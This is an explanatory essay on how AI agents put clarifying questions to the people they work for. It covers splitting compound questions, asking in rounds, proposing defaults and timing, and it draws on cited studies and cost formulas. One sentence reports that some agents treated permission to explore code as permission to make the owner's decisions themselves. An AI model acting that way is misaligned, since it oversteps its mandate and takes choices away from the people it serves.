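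An agent could use aviation's readback, in which whoever receives an instruction repeats it. The agent receives an instruction when the owner answers its question. If she has typed "yes" to the compound question, the agent can reply, "I'll merge the duplicates. I'm leaving the old table in place until you choose whether to delete or archive it." Merging is still risky because her "yes" may have been about the table, so the agent should keep a copy of the separate records until she has had a chance to object.

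### No direct test with AI agents

No published experiment appears to compare compound questions from an AI agent with single-decision ones. The tests of agents described earlier compared asking with not asking, or different methods of choosing what to ask. To test the effect of splitting questions, researchers could assign each participant a preference for each of several decisions, give half of the participants compound questions and the other half separate ones, and count how often the agent acts against those preferences.

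Simulated users would be a poor substitute for people in this experiment. Li and colleagues cite evidence that simulated users write longer replies than people do. If a language model answered the compound question with "Yes, merge the duplicates, but please keep the old table", the experiment would miss the ambiguity of a busy owner's "yes".

### Splitting a compound question

An agent can check a question before sending it by listing the short replies it might get and the action it would take after each. If two owners who want different things could give the same reply, the agent should rewrite the question. It should also check whether the question assumes anything the owner hasn't decided. The table applies both checks to the examples above.

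| Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| Should I merge the duplicates and delete the old table? | Should I merge duplicate records or leave them separate? Should I delete the old table after the move or archive it? |
| Should I delete the old table today or on Friday? | Should I delete the old table or archive it? Only if she chooses to delete it: today or on Friday? |
| Should I not merge the duplicates? | Should I merge duplicate records or leave them separate? |
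| May I run the import script? It merges duplicates and emails all customers when it finishes. | Should I merge duplicate records or leave them separate? Should I email the customers about the change or say nothing? After she has answered: may I run the import script with these settings? |

Each rewritten question names its options, so the owner can answer in a word or two. If she reads the question quickly, "merge" is still clear, but "yes" could be misunderstood because she and the agent may have different questions in mind. When the agent sends several questions in one message, the options also need different names from one question to the next. If she could "keep" the duplicates and "keep" the old table, a reply of "keep" would be ambiguous.

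Checkboxes partly solve this problem. The agent could ask, "Which of these should I do?" and list merging and deleting as separate boxes. Each tick then refers to one action, but an empty box could mean that the owner refused the action or overlooked it.

Splitting the question takes a little more of the owner's time, and a rough calculation shows when that is worthwhile. Suppose the second question takes her two minutes, half of all owners want to keep the old table, and an owner who lost it by mistake would work 1,000 minutes to get it back. If a fraction m of owners overlook the second half of the compound question and say "yes", the average loss is m × 0.5 × 1,000 minutes. This exceeds two minutes once m is above 0.004, or one owner in 250. If a mistake took only ten minutes to correct, m would have to be above 0.4. An agent can therefore combine trivial decisions in one question, though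 it usually doesn't need to ask about them at all.

### Choices that belong together

Some choices should stay in one question because only certain combinations make sense. For example, an agent that finds two records for the same customer needs to know which address to keep only if it merges them. It can ask one question with three options: leave the records separate, merge them and keep the newest address, or merge them and keep the address on the latest invoice. This is still one decision because each answer tells the agent exactly what to do.

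Listing combinations as options works only for small sets of decisions. The decisions about the duplicates and the old table have four combinations, which is the most options that Claude Code's question tool allows. All four of the owner's decisions, with two options each, would have sixteen.

Sometimes every combination of answers is possible, but the owner's preference on one question depends on her answer to the other. She may be happy to merge the duplicates if the old table is archived, since the agent could use it to separate a father and son whose records were merged by mistake. If the table will be deleted, she may prefer to leave the duplicates alone. The agent can ask about the table first, then tell her whether a wrong merge could be undone when it asks about the duplicates.

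## One question at a time or several together

An agent that has given each decision its own question may still have several questions. It can ask them one at a time, waiting for each answer, or put them all in one message. It can also ask in rounds, where each message contains only questions that don't depend on one another's answers. The choice affects how often the owner has to leave her customers and how much she knows when she answers.

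### Sorting decisions into rounds

Matt Pocock (2026), in *The /grilling Skill*, describes how a coding agent can work out the rounds. A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent loads for one kind of work. With this one, the agent interviews a person about a plan before anyone acts on it. The procedure comes down to four steps:

1. List the decisions that the plan leaves open.
2. Mark which decisions depend on which.
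3. Ask, in one numbered message, every question whose prerequisites are already settled. Pocock calls this set the frontier.
4. Work out the frontier again from the answers, and repeat until no questions are left.

The agent then waits for the person to confirm that they both understand the plan the same way before it starts work.

The move of the customer records would take two rounds:

| Decision | Depends on | Round |
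|---|---|---|
| Delete the old table or archive it | Nothing | 1 |
| Which date format to use | Nothing | 1 |
| Email the customers or say nothing | Nothing | 1 |
| Merge duplicates or leave them separate | What happens to the old table | 2 |
| Send the email before or after the move | Whether there will be an email | 2 |

If the owner decides against the email, the agent doesn't need to ask the last question. The minimum number of rounds is the length of the longest chain of dependent decisions, which is two here. Thirteen independent decisions would fit in one round, but if each depended on the one before, the agent would have to ask them one at a time over thirteen rounds.

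The agent may also need to look up a fact before it can ask a question. Pocock's agent sends a helper to look the fact up and meanwhile asks the questions that don't depend on it. If the agent is still checking whether the accounting program reads from the old table, it can ask about the dates and the email and save the question about the table for later.

The second step is the least reliable. Pocock points out that the agent judges the dependencies itself rather than computing them from a graph, so it can put two questions in one round and find out later that one answer should have changed the other. His only safeguard is that the person can point out the connection, and the agent then reopens the affected questions in the next round. The owner has to notice the connection first, and she may not know that the agent would need the old table to separate two merged customers.

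### What each arrangement costs

Going back to the conversation takes the owner some time whether she finds one question there or five. Four quantities describe the total:

- k, the number of questions
- r, the number of rounds
- s, the minutes she needs to return to the conversation and remember what it was about
- a, the minutes she needs for each answer

The total is r × s + k × a. The table uses 13 questions, which Pocock says typically take about three rounds. The values of s and a are invented, and a is half a minute throughout.

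| | Rounds | Minutes if she is busy elsewhere (s = 4) | Minutes if she is at the screen (s = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 13 | 58.5 | 9.75 |
| In three rounds | 3 | 18.5 | 7.25 |
| All at once | 1 | 10.5 | 6.75 |

Asking in rounds saves the busy owner 40 minutes, but only two and a half if she is already sitting in front of the agent. The agent's delay also depends on how quickly she notices its messages. If its questions block its work and she takes 20 minutes to notice each message, 13 separate questions delay it by more than four hours, compared with one hour for three rounds.

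Asking everything at once appears to take the least time in both columns, but the table is based on a fixed list of 13 questions. A single message also has to include questions that an earlier answer would have made pointless, such as when to send an email that the owner doesn't want. Each of these adds half a minute, and a single message otherwise saves the busy owner eight minutes compared with three rounds, so it would take longer only if it included more than 16 pointless questions.

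The better argument for rounds is that people answer dependent questions badly when they don't yet know what those questions depend on. Suppose, as before, that a wrong decision about the duplicates wastes 120 minutes. Three rounds are then worth the extra eight minutes if they lower the chance of that mistake by more than about seven percentage points.

The extra eight minutes can also shrink, because the owner loses the full four minutes on a round only if she has gone back to her customers since the last one. If the agent has the next round ready within 15 seconds, she can answer all three rounds in one sitting, and the total is 4 + 2 × 0.25 + 6.5, or 11 minutes. That is half a minute more than a single long list, and the agent can still adapt each round to her earlier answers.

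### How a popular interview skill moved to rounds

Pocock's skill didn't use rounds at first. The March version, given in *My 'Grill Me' Skill Went Viral* (Pocock, 2026), is a few lines long and tells the agent to go down each branch of the plan and resolve the dependencies between decisions "one by one". Sessions often lasted about 45 minutes. SkillsMP's *grill-with-docs*, an adaptation in an online directory of skills, explicitly tells the agent to ask one question at a time and wait for feedback on each before continuing.

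Releasebot's *mattpocock Release Notes* (2026) records the later changes. In July, Pocock separated facts from decisions, much as OpenAI does for Codex. He had previously told the agent to explore the code whenever that could answer a question, and some agents took this as permission to make the decisions too. Rounds first appeared as a separate skill, skills.sh's *batch-grill-me*, which had 16,400 installs within days. On 5 August, Pocock made them the standard behaviour of the main skill. According to the notes, he did this to reduce the number of exchanges, but they include no figures on session length or plan quality since the change.

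The change reached many people, since skills.sh's *grilling* (2026) lists 1.1 million installs. Users report a recurring bug in which the skill fails to load. Without the instructions, the agent improvises an interview and, according to Pocock, asks all its questions at once.

Each question in a round has a number, a title and a recommended answer on a separate line, so the person can reply "1 yes, 2 the second option". The number ties each "yes" to one question, which removes much of the ambiguity of a bare "yes" after a compound question. A person who agreed with a recommendation still sometimes had to answer "no" because of how the question was worded. Under the current text, the agent must word every question so that "yes" accepts the recommendation.

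### Why some people switch back

Pocock says that a large part of his audience prefers single questions, though he gives no numbers. He mentions people who read slowly, work in a second language, or find that a single question helps them focus. He treats the old behaviour of asking one question at a time as a supported setting, and anyone can restore it with one line in the agent's standing instructions.

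The formula can explain these preferences if a can vary. It assumes that an answer takes half a minute whether the question arrives alone or with four others, but someone who reads slowly may have to reread a long message several times to find their place. For 13 questions, single questions are better than three rounds for a person at the screen if they save at least about 12 seconds per answer. For a person who needs four minutes to return each time, they would need to save about three minutes per answer, which is hardly possible when an answer takes half a minute. So single questions suit a live interview, but they suit an owner who is serving customers much less, even if she reads slowly.

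Other users object that when the agent asks a whole round of questions at once, it misses the questions that their earlier answers would have raised. Pocock replies that the agent works out each new round from scratch, so those questions come up one round later. He concedes that something is lost when the agent misjudges whether one question depends on another.

Other developers' instructions are split. Nous Research's *Grill Me*, a skill for the Hermes agent, adopts Pocock's rounds. *Build Plan Interviewer*, a skill on GitHub, has the agent ask exactly one question per turn, each with a recommended answer. A variant on SkillsMP also asks one at a time and stops after 15 questions. All three share features with Pocock's skill, such as the recommended answers or the tree of decisions, so they are not independent evidence for either method. Claude Code and Gemini CLI allow at most four questions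 per call, so a round of ten would take three calls.

In his changelog on AIHero, Pocock describes a session about a garden office in which the agent was questioning him, although the person to ask was his wife. He built a separate skill that writes a questionnaire for someone outside the conversation, and he and his wife worked through it in a shared document. A questionnaire would also suit the owner's accountant, who may be the only person who knows whether anyone still needs the old table. Every extra exchange with him would go through the owner, so s is large and a single complete list makes sense.

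### Batched questions in a test with people

Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ProCompNav*, tested on real people whether it helps to ask questions close together. Their robot has to find one particular object, such as a cabinet, in a building that has several. In an earlier method, the robot asked the user about each cabinet as it came across it. In the new method, the robot first explores and collects candidates, usually five, then asks yes-or-no questions that each rule out some of them, such as whether there is a red box nearby. Each question depends on the previous answer, so the robot can't send them as a list, but it can ask them within seconds of one another.

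The researchers ran two online studies with 20 people each. In one, participants answered yes-or-no questions and open questions about the same pictured objects. In the other, they answered three yes-or-no questions on each of two schedules. The batched schedule delivered the questions about five seconds apart after a wait of nearly three minutes. The interleaved schedule delivered a question roughly once a minute. The total wait was about the same on both schedules, and participants could do other work until they heard a notification.

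| | Median time per answer | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 9.25 seconds | 0 of 20 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 2.69 seconds | 20 of 20 |
| Interleaved delivery | 6.27 seconds | 6 of 20 |
| Batched delivery | 5.28 seconds | 14 of 20 |

The evidence for batching is weak. If the participants had chosen at random, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time. Only 12 of the 20 answered faster with batched delivery. The study also measured little of how interruptions disrupt work, because it timed people from when a question appeared to when they answered it and left out the time they needed to get back into their other work.

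The preference for yes-or-no questions is much clearer, but each person answered 13 yes-or-no questions and 27 open ones, because the researchers kept the sequences that the two methods had produced. People may have disliked the open questions partly because there were about twice as many. The format affects a in the cost formula, but this effect is small compared with that of s. Over 13 questions, the difference between 9.25 and 2.69 seconds per question adds up to less than a minute and a half, whereas the busy owner saves four minutes each time she doesn't have to return.

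Questions about a pictured cabinet are also easier than the ones an agent usually has for its human. Participants could look up the answer in the picture, which stayed on the screen, and faced no consequences if they were wrong. The instructions in the delivery study even said that incorrect answers were acceptable. The owner can't look up whether to archive the old table. She has to think about her accountant, her tax records and what she might need next year, and a second question five seconds later could cut that thinking short. The participants were also all Koreans in their twenties or thirties whom the researchers recruited through colleagues and acquaintances, which is a further reason not to rely on the exact figures.

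The robot's simulated runs, in which a language model played the user, support gathering information before asking. In one set of buildings, the robot found the right object in 10.5% of runs when it asked about each object as it appeared. When it collected candidates first but still asked open questions about each, it succeeded in 17.5% of runs, with about four questions per run. The full method reached 23.7% with about two questions per run, because it chose questions that separated the remaining candidates.

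This approach differs from Pocock's, in which the agent asks whatever it can while the research is still running. Pocock's way avoids idle time when the owner is at the screen. If she is busy elsewhere, the agent may do better to finish its research first, so that nothing delays the later rounds and she comes back only once.

In a chain of dependent questions, one wrong answer affects everything after it. When Kwon and colleagues reversed 20% of the simulated user's yes-or-no answers, success fell from 23.7% to 17.1%. With open questions, altering the same share of answers barely reduced success, from 17.5% to 16.9%. The robot could not bring back an object it had ruled out by mistake. An agent that asks in rounds should keep the questions it has dropped, so it can return to them if the owner changes an earlier answer.

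### How many questions help

Pocock (2026), in *The /grill-me Skill*, sets no limit on the number of questions and calls 46 questions in four rounds an ordinary session. He says 200 questions usually mean the plan is too large and advises splitting it, partly because the agent's questions get worse as the conversation fills the model's working memory. Two tests with simulated users suggest that the benefit of asking more questions levels off much sooner, at least for the tasks they cover.

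Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, had models put all their questions about a software problem in one message before an agent began the repair. As in the Ambig-SWE test, the reports lacked details, and a simulated user answered from the original versions. Success levelled off as the number of questions rose, and a smaller share of the questions could be answered from the original report. The models chose how many questions to ask, so success may have levelled off partly because harder problems prompted more questions.

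A comparison on 250 problems is more informative because the same agent did the repairs each time and only the source of the questions changed. The researchers trained Clariti, a small model, to ask about useful details a user could supply.

| Source of the questions | Questions per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
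| Clariti | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Full report, no questions | 0 | 41.6% |

Clariti solved only three more problems than GPT-5 but asked about 40% fewer questions. Clariti asked about error messages and other signs of what had gone wrong in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. Asking less was not enough by itself, since a version of Clariti trained without the reward for answerable questions asked 2.5 questions per problem and solved 24.4% of the problems, hardly more than the agent solved without asking any.

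Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, studied questions asked one at a time during the work. Their agent handled simulated customer requests for a shop and an airline, and a second model could ask the customer a question after each action. The researchers varied the maximum number of questions. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at intermediate limits, then levelled off or fell, most clearly for the airline. A limit of two questions shortened the work but did not raise the success rate. Success kept improving as the limit rose from six to 16, but beyond 16 the agent took more steps without solving more tasks.

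The researchers think that surplus questions distract the agent by filling its context with irrelevant material. This problem is separate from the demand on the human's time, and the test can show it because the simulated customer doesn't tire. But the exact peak is unreliable because the test had only 50 airline tasks, and the limit was a maximum, so the agent may have asked fewer questions than it was allowed.

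Deng and colleagues also trained a model to choose its questions by how much the answers revealed. The reward for each question was the increase, after the answer, in the probability the model assigned to the customer's true goal, measured as the average log-probability of the goal's words. If the model asked nothing, the reward was zero. The trained model asked 1.3 questions per task, and the agent succeeded in 17.8% of tasks. Before training, the model asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agent succeeded in 14.9%, slightly less often than with no questions.

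The two tests suggest that an agent should judge each question separately instead of filling a quota, though neither can show how many questions a person will put up with. Sending questions in rounds can change which ones are worth asking. On its own, a question about the date format would take the busy owner four and a half minutes, far more than the one minute that a guess loses on average. In a round that the agent is sending anyway, the same question adds only half a minute and becomes worth asking.

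That calculation holds only while the owner still thinks about each answer. Pocock warns of people who reply "agreed" forty times and end up with a plan that the agent wrote. He also advises against discussing questions that nobody can answer without seeing an example, because the agent keeps rephrasing them while the person keeps guessing. If the owner can't say whether she wants records merged, the agent can merge ten of them in a copy and show her the result before it asks again.

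## Proposing a default answer

A proposed default is an answer that the agent recommends and asks the human to confirm or change. Pocock's interview skill includes one with every question, mainly to save the person effort. If the agent moving the customer records asks about the date format and adds, "I suggest day first, as on your invoices", the owner only has to check the suggestion and type "yes".

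A default also gives the user something concrete to correct. If the agent asks what to do with duplicates, she may not know where to begin. If it proposes merging any two records that share a name and an address, she may think of a father and son who share both. She also learns how the agent defines a duplicate, which she would not learn from a neutral question.

The drawback is that she may accept a wrong answer that she would never have chosen on her own.

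### Forms of the same proposal

An agent can propose a default to the owner gently or forcefully. The table shows a neutral question, followed by three ways to propose the day-first format.

| Form | What the owner sees | To accept | To choose something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default | Day first or year first? | Pick one | Pick the other |
| Recommended option | "Day first (Recommended)" at the top of the list, then "Year first" | Pick the first | Pick the second |
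| Preselected option | The same list with "Day first" already ticked | Press Enter | Move the tick, then press Enter |
| Announcement | I'll use day first unless you object | Do nothing | Write back |

The push probably grows from top to bottom, because accepting takes less and less effort compared with refusing. A recommended option still requires the owner to choose, but if she doesn't reply to an announcement, the agent can't tell whether she agrees or hasn't seen it. An announcement also makes the proposed default the fallback on silence, which is what the agent does if no answer comes. The two can differ, since an agent can recommend emailing the customers and still send nothing until the owner replies.

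Whatever the form, the recommendation has to fit the question's wording so that "yes" accepts it, which Pocock's skill did not always ensure.

### When a default reduces errors

Three quantities determine whether a default leads to fewer wrong decisions than a neutral question:

- d, the chance that the default is right
- q, the chance that the human catches a wrong default
- h, the chance that the human would choose wrongly without a default

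With a default, a mistake gets through when the default is wrong and the human misses it. The default therefore reduces errors when:

(1 − d) × (1 − q) < h

| | Strong grounds | Weak grounds |
|---|---|---|
| d, chance that the default is right | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| q, chance of catching a wrong one | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| h, error rate without a default | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Error rate with the default | 0.05 | 0.21 |

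The first default halves the errors, and the second more than doubles them. The human would have to catch two thirds of the second default's wrong answers to keep errors from increasing.

If the agent is wrong no more often than the human would be, a default can't add errors even if the human accepts every one. So q matters only when the agent is less reliable than the human. This is common with decision questions, because the owner usually knows what she wants better than the agent does. In the earlier example, the agent's guess about the duplicates had a 30% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% after asking her. If the agent proposed guesses like that as defaults, she would have to catch five of every six wrong defaults to keep the error rate at 5%.

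The condition leaves out people who reject a correct default and choose something worse. If w is the chance that this happens when the default is correct, the left side grows by d × w. The first default in the table would still reduce errors if w were below about 0.055.

A default that adds errors can still be worthwhile if it saves enough time. The second default adds 11 errors per hundred questions. If it saves the owner two minutes per question, it saves time overall when a mistake takes less than about 18 minutes to fix. A weak default is therefore acceptable for the date format, which takes ten minutes to fix, but not for merging records.

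### How strongly people follow defaults

The largest body of evidence on defaults comes from studies of forms and purchases. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared opt-out, where an option applied unless the person declined it, with opt-in, where it applied only if the person asked for it. In choices between two outcomes, opt-out raised the share of people who ended up with the option by an average of 27 percentage points.

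A neutral question lies between opt-in and opt-out, so adding a default to one would probably change fewer answers than switching from opt-in to opt-out. The effect of defaults also varied widely. Defaults produced a statistically significant increase in uptake in 46 datasets, a significant decrease in two, and an unclear effect in ten.

To find out why, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate the studies on three possible causes. Defaults had more effect when they looked like a recommendation or like the existing state of affairs. The analysis found no sign that the effort of switching mattered, though that effort hardly varied across the studies. An agent's proposed default is openly a recommendation, so it may influence the owner even if she can reject it with one keystroke. The paper also cites an experiment in which defaults worked less well on people who distrusted whoever had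 set them. An owner who trusts her agent because its earlier defaults were good may therefore accept a badly founded one.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust averages of this kind. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of unpublished studies and found that, if anything, large effects were missing. But *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a different collection of studies on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. Correcting for the tendency to publish favourable results reduced the average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. The paper gave no separate figure for defaults.

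The blog post *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) objects that the near-zero average follows from the correction's assumption that the true effects are spread evenly on both sides of their mean. Because 91% of the estimates in the collection were positive, that assumption implies that many negative results went unpublished. But many small positive effects and a few large ones would produce much the same estimates. The post estimates that about seven in ten of the significant positive results would be significant again in an exact repetition, though real repetitions are rarely exact.

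Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied and that some nudges might work, so the dispute is mostly about the average. For an agent, the conditions under which defaults have a strong effect matter more. In four experiments and a combined analysis that added four pilot studies, White et al. (2021) found that defaults had a larger effect when people had little time to decide. When people had longer, the advantage was trivial or absent, according to *The Limits of Defaults*. An owner who reads the question between two customers has little time. A default also saves the most trouble for someone in her position, so the agent has the most reason to offer one when she is least likely to examine it.

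### Good and bad defaults in a game

People may follow a default with or without checking it. An experiment by Callaway and colleagues helps to distinguish these cases, because the researchers knew which answer was best. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) reports how people played the game. Each player chose one of several baskets that held different numbers of prizes. The player could see how many points each kind of prize was worth, but lost two points each time they uncovered how many prizes of one kind a basket held. In half of the games, the player could first accept or decline a default, the basket with the most prizes in total. That basket was often a good choice, but one with fewer prizes could be worth more.

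| | No default offered | Default offered |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the basket with the most prizes | 51% | 88% |
| Average points after costs | 160.9 | 174.9 |

Choosing at random would have earned 150 points, and perfect play about 184. The default therefore closed roughly 60% of the gap between people's scores without it and the best possible score. It raised their scores even though they accepted it just as often when another basket was better.

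If the owner, like the players, accepted 88% of defaults whether they were right or wrong, q would be 0.12. With h at 0.1, the agent's defaults would have to be right at least 89% of the time to avoid adding errors. This estimate may be too pessimistic for an agent's question, because the players got no reason for the default and had to pay to check it.

In another version of the game, players saw a suggestion, such as a message to consider basket 6 because it held eight of one prize. They took the suggested basket in 37% of games when the message came at the start and in 34% when it came after they had chosen. Their scores hardly changed. These results are not good evidence that a suggestion is far weaker than a default, because the early suggestions pointed to a random basket, whereas half of the players would have chosen the default basket anyway.

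Cherep and colleagues also had language models play. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose the default basket every time a default was offered. Those models are old, but the result is a reason to be careful when testing defaults on simulated users. A simulated user that accepts every default would exaggerate both the benefit of good defaults and the harm of bad ones, compared with their effects on people.

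### Recommendations from AI systems

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). The simple error condition counts only over-reliance, but under-reliance can do more damage.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets in which people judged, with and without AI advice, questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person's first judgment, the person switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where the AI was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Right advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 5.3 (both figures are derived by subtraction from the paper's other comparisons). Accuracy rose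 by about three points overall because most of the advice was right.

The paper gives a formula for accuracy with advice that includes both kinds of mistake. In the notation used here, with f as the chance that a person switches to wrong advice and u as the chance that they take up right advice, the error rate is:

(1 − h) × (1 − d) × f + h × (1 − d) + h × d × (1 − u)

The first term covers people who were right but switched to the AI's wrong answer, the second covers cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake, and the third covers people who reject advice that would have corrected them. The formula assumes that there are two options and that the person and the AI err independently. The table applies it with Berger and colleagues' averages, f = 0.20 and u = 0.34.

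| | Agent less reliable | Agent more reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wrong | 30% | 5% |
| Owner wrong on her own | 5% | 30% |
| Owner wrong after seeing the recommendation | 9.5% | 21% |

In the left column, recommendations nearly double the owner's errors, even though she rejects most of the bad ones. In the right column, they reduce her errors, but she would make far fewer still if she accepted every recommendation, and almost all of her remaining errors come from rejecting good ones.

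These averages describe people who had already made up their minds. An owner who sees the default before thinking about the question has no judgment of her own yet. Anchoring, the pull of a first answer on later judgment, would probably make her accept more of the agent's answers, both right and wrong.

People did worse at catching mistakes in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors gave a wrong answer 66% of the time and participants from Prolific 75.5%. That puts q at about 0.34 and 0.25, close to the 0.3 in the weak example above. Some would have been wrong without the AI, but people who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on these questions.

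Recommendations did better in a legal task where people could check them. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, recruited 66 law students to review debt cases and decide whether each case file satisfied each legal requirement. (A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit.) Half of the reviews came with an AI recommendation that quoted the relevant passage and linked to the page.

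With the recommendations, students were right 5.3 percentage points more often and needed about a quarter less time per requirement. When judging whether the file proved the date of the last payment, students alone were wrong 22% of the time, the AI 13% and students with the AI 12%. The AI was more reliable than the unaided students on all seven requirements, so its recommendations helped even though students checked them imperfectly. Students with the AI caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

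The study had no group that received recommendations without quotations, so its results don't show how much the quotations contributed. Students saved the most time on requirements that otherwise meant searching many pages for a fact. This suggests that a default works well when checking an answer is quicker than finding one. An agent can make the date format quick to check by showing the owner an invoice, but it has no document to quote on whether she wants her customers to get an email.

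People also need a reason to check. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that badly aligned incentives can push even a perfectly rational person towards over-reliance. An employee who answers the agent on the owner's behalf could be in that position, since checking takes his own time and the owner bears most of the loss if he doesn't check.

### When it is better to require a choice

An agent can leave out the default and wait for the owner to choose. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied what happened when an American company stopped requiring a choice. Until late 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the retirement savings plan. The company then switched to a telephone system that left employees out of the plan unless they called. It made the change for administrative convenience, so the researchers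 could compare people hired shortly before and after it.

The required choice raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points. Three months after joining, employees who had to choose were saving about as much as those who didn't have to choose would be after 30 months. Employees who ignored the form faced no real penalty and were left out of the plan, but the company didn't publicise this, and only about 5% failed to reply. The researchers think other changes to the plan at the same time made joining more attractive for the employees who didn't have to choose, which would mean that the true effect of the required choice was larger. They could not separate the effect of the required choice from the effect of replacing paper with a telephone.

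Carroll and colleagues conclude from a mathematical model that requiring a choice is best when people want very different things and tend to put off deciding. A default is better when the same answer would suit most people, or when they know less about the matter than whoever sets the default. By that test, a default suits the date format but not the email, because one owner would want to reassure her customers and another would rather not bother them.

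If an agent offers a default, it should usually be the answer the owner is least likely to change. *Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller-Gastell, 2021) shows that minimising the number of people who opt out is close to optimal under a wide range of conditions. But an owner may also leave a default unchanged because they aren't paying attention. *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) argues that the best policy may be to minimise changes or to make people choose actively, depending on whether they stick with a default out of preference or by mistake.

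Similarly, if an agent's log shows that owners accept 95% of the defaults, the agent may have excellent judgment, or the owners may be typing "yes" without reading. A developer could find out by asking some owners the same question without a default. If 95% accept "archive" when the agent recommends it but only 60% choose it from a neutral list, the default accounts for much of the agreement.

### Writing a default that people can check

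A useful default comes with a reason the owner can verify. She can check "Day first, as on your invoices" against her invoices, but she has to take the agent's word for "Day first, which is best practice." This matters because explanations in general have a mixed record. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in whether explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Worledge and colleagues cite studies in which free-form explanations made people accept more wrong recommendations, and others in which evidence they could check made them accept fewer.

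The agent should also state what will happen if she accepts and whether it can undo the result. The alternatives have to be ones that a sensible person might choose, and the agent should describe them as fairly as the default. "Merge duplicates (Recommended)" followed by "Keep a messy database" isn't a choice. Compare these two versions of a question about the duplicates:

| Weak | Better |
|---|---|
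| Should I merge duplicates or leave them? I recommend merging, for cleaner data. | I found 180 pairs of records with the same name, email address and phone number. Should I merge each pair or leave them separate? I suggest merging, so each customer gets one bill instead of two. I'll keep a copy of the originals, so I can separate any pair later. Leaving them separate is better if some customers keep two accounts on purpose. |

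The better version is longer, but the owner learns from it what would make the default wrong. If she knows that several builders keep one account per site, the last sentence will probably remind her of them. She may never think of those builders if she reads only about cleaner data.

The agent also improved the default by narrowing it. Suppose another 20 pairs share only a name and an address. A recommendation to merge all 200 would mix strong cases with weak ones. The agent instead proposes a default for the 180 and asks about the 20 separately, which raises d for the default and lets the owner decide about the father and son.

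### When to offer no default

The agent should leave out the default when it has weak grounds for one, unless a mistake would be easy to fix. It should also leave it out when the answer depends on the owner's taste or values, because she is almost always more reliable than the agent on those questions. And it should not recommend an act that nobody can undo, since one careless "yes" could do harm that outweighs all the time that defaults save. In these cases, it can still describe the consequences of each option.

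Leaving the default off some questions may make them stand out. If every question in a round carries a recommendation, the owner can answer them all with "yes", whereas a question without one makes her stop and choose. None of these experiments tested this guess, but it would fit the finding of Zheng and colleagues that people check less carefully once they have discussed a topic with an assistant. Saying "yes" to a default may also leave the owner feeling that she has dealt with the matter.

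For the four choices in the customer records, the agent could proceed as follows:

| Decision | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Date format | Day first | The invoices use it, and the agent can change it in minutes |
| Duplicates | Merge the 180 close matches; none for the other 20 | The evidence is strong for the first group and weak for the second |
| Old table | Archive | The owner can still delete it later |
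| Email to customers | None | It depends on how she treats her customers, and nobody can take it back |

The agent should withdraw its default of keeping the old table if it finds signs that she has promised to erase old customer data, because keeping the table could break that promise.

When an agent asks a user whether to send an email, it should hold back any finished draft until she has decided. A draft would give her something to correct, but it would also shift her attention from whether to send the email to its wording.

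## Choosing the moment to ask

An answer helps an agent most before it has built anything on a guess, but a question disrupts the person least at a natural pause between tasks. These two moments often differ. Suppose the agent moving the customer records finds the duplicates at 10:05, while the owner is helping a customer who will stay until 10:25. Asking at once would interrupt the sale, but if the agent waits, it may do 20 minutes of work based on a wrong guess. The agent can use the ask-or-guess formula to decide whether to ask about the duplicates, but not when.

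### How fast an answer loses value

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much worse agents perform when an answer arrives late. They removed a piece of information from the instructions for each of 84 tasks and supplied it partway through the work, for example by telling the agent that the result should be a CSV file. The agents could not ask for it. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the same model typically needed with full instructions. The agents also did every task with full instructions and without ever receiving the missing information.

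The missing information was a goal (what to deliver), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or threshold) or context. The table covers two of the three task sets, MCP-Atlas (short jobs with software tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repairs). Each figure is the percentage of model-and-task pairs in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | No answer | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
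|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| MCP-Atlas: input | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| MCP-Atlas: constraint | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| MCP-Atlas: context | 60 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
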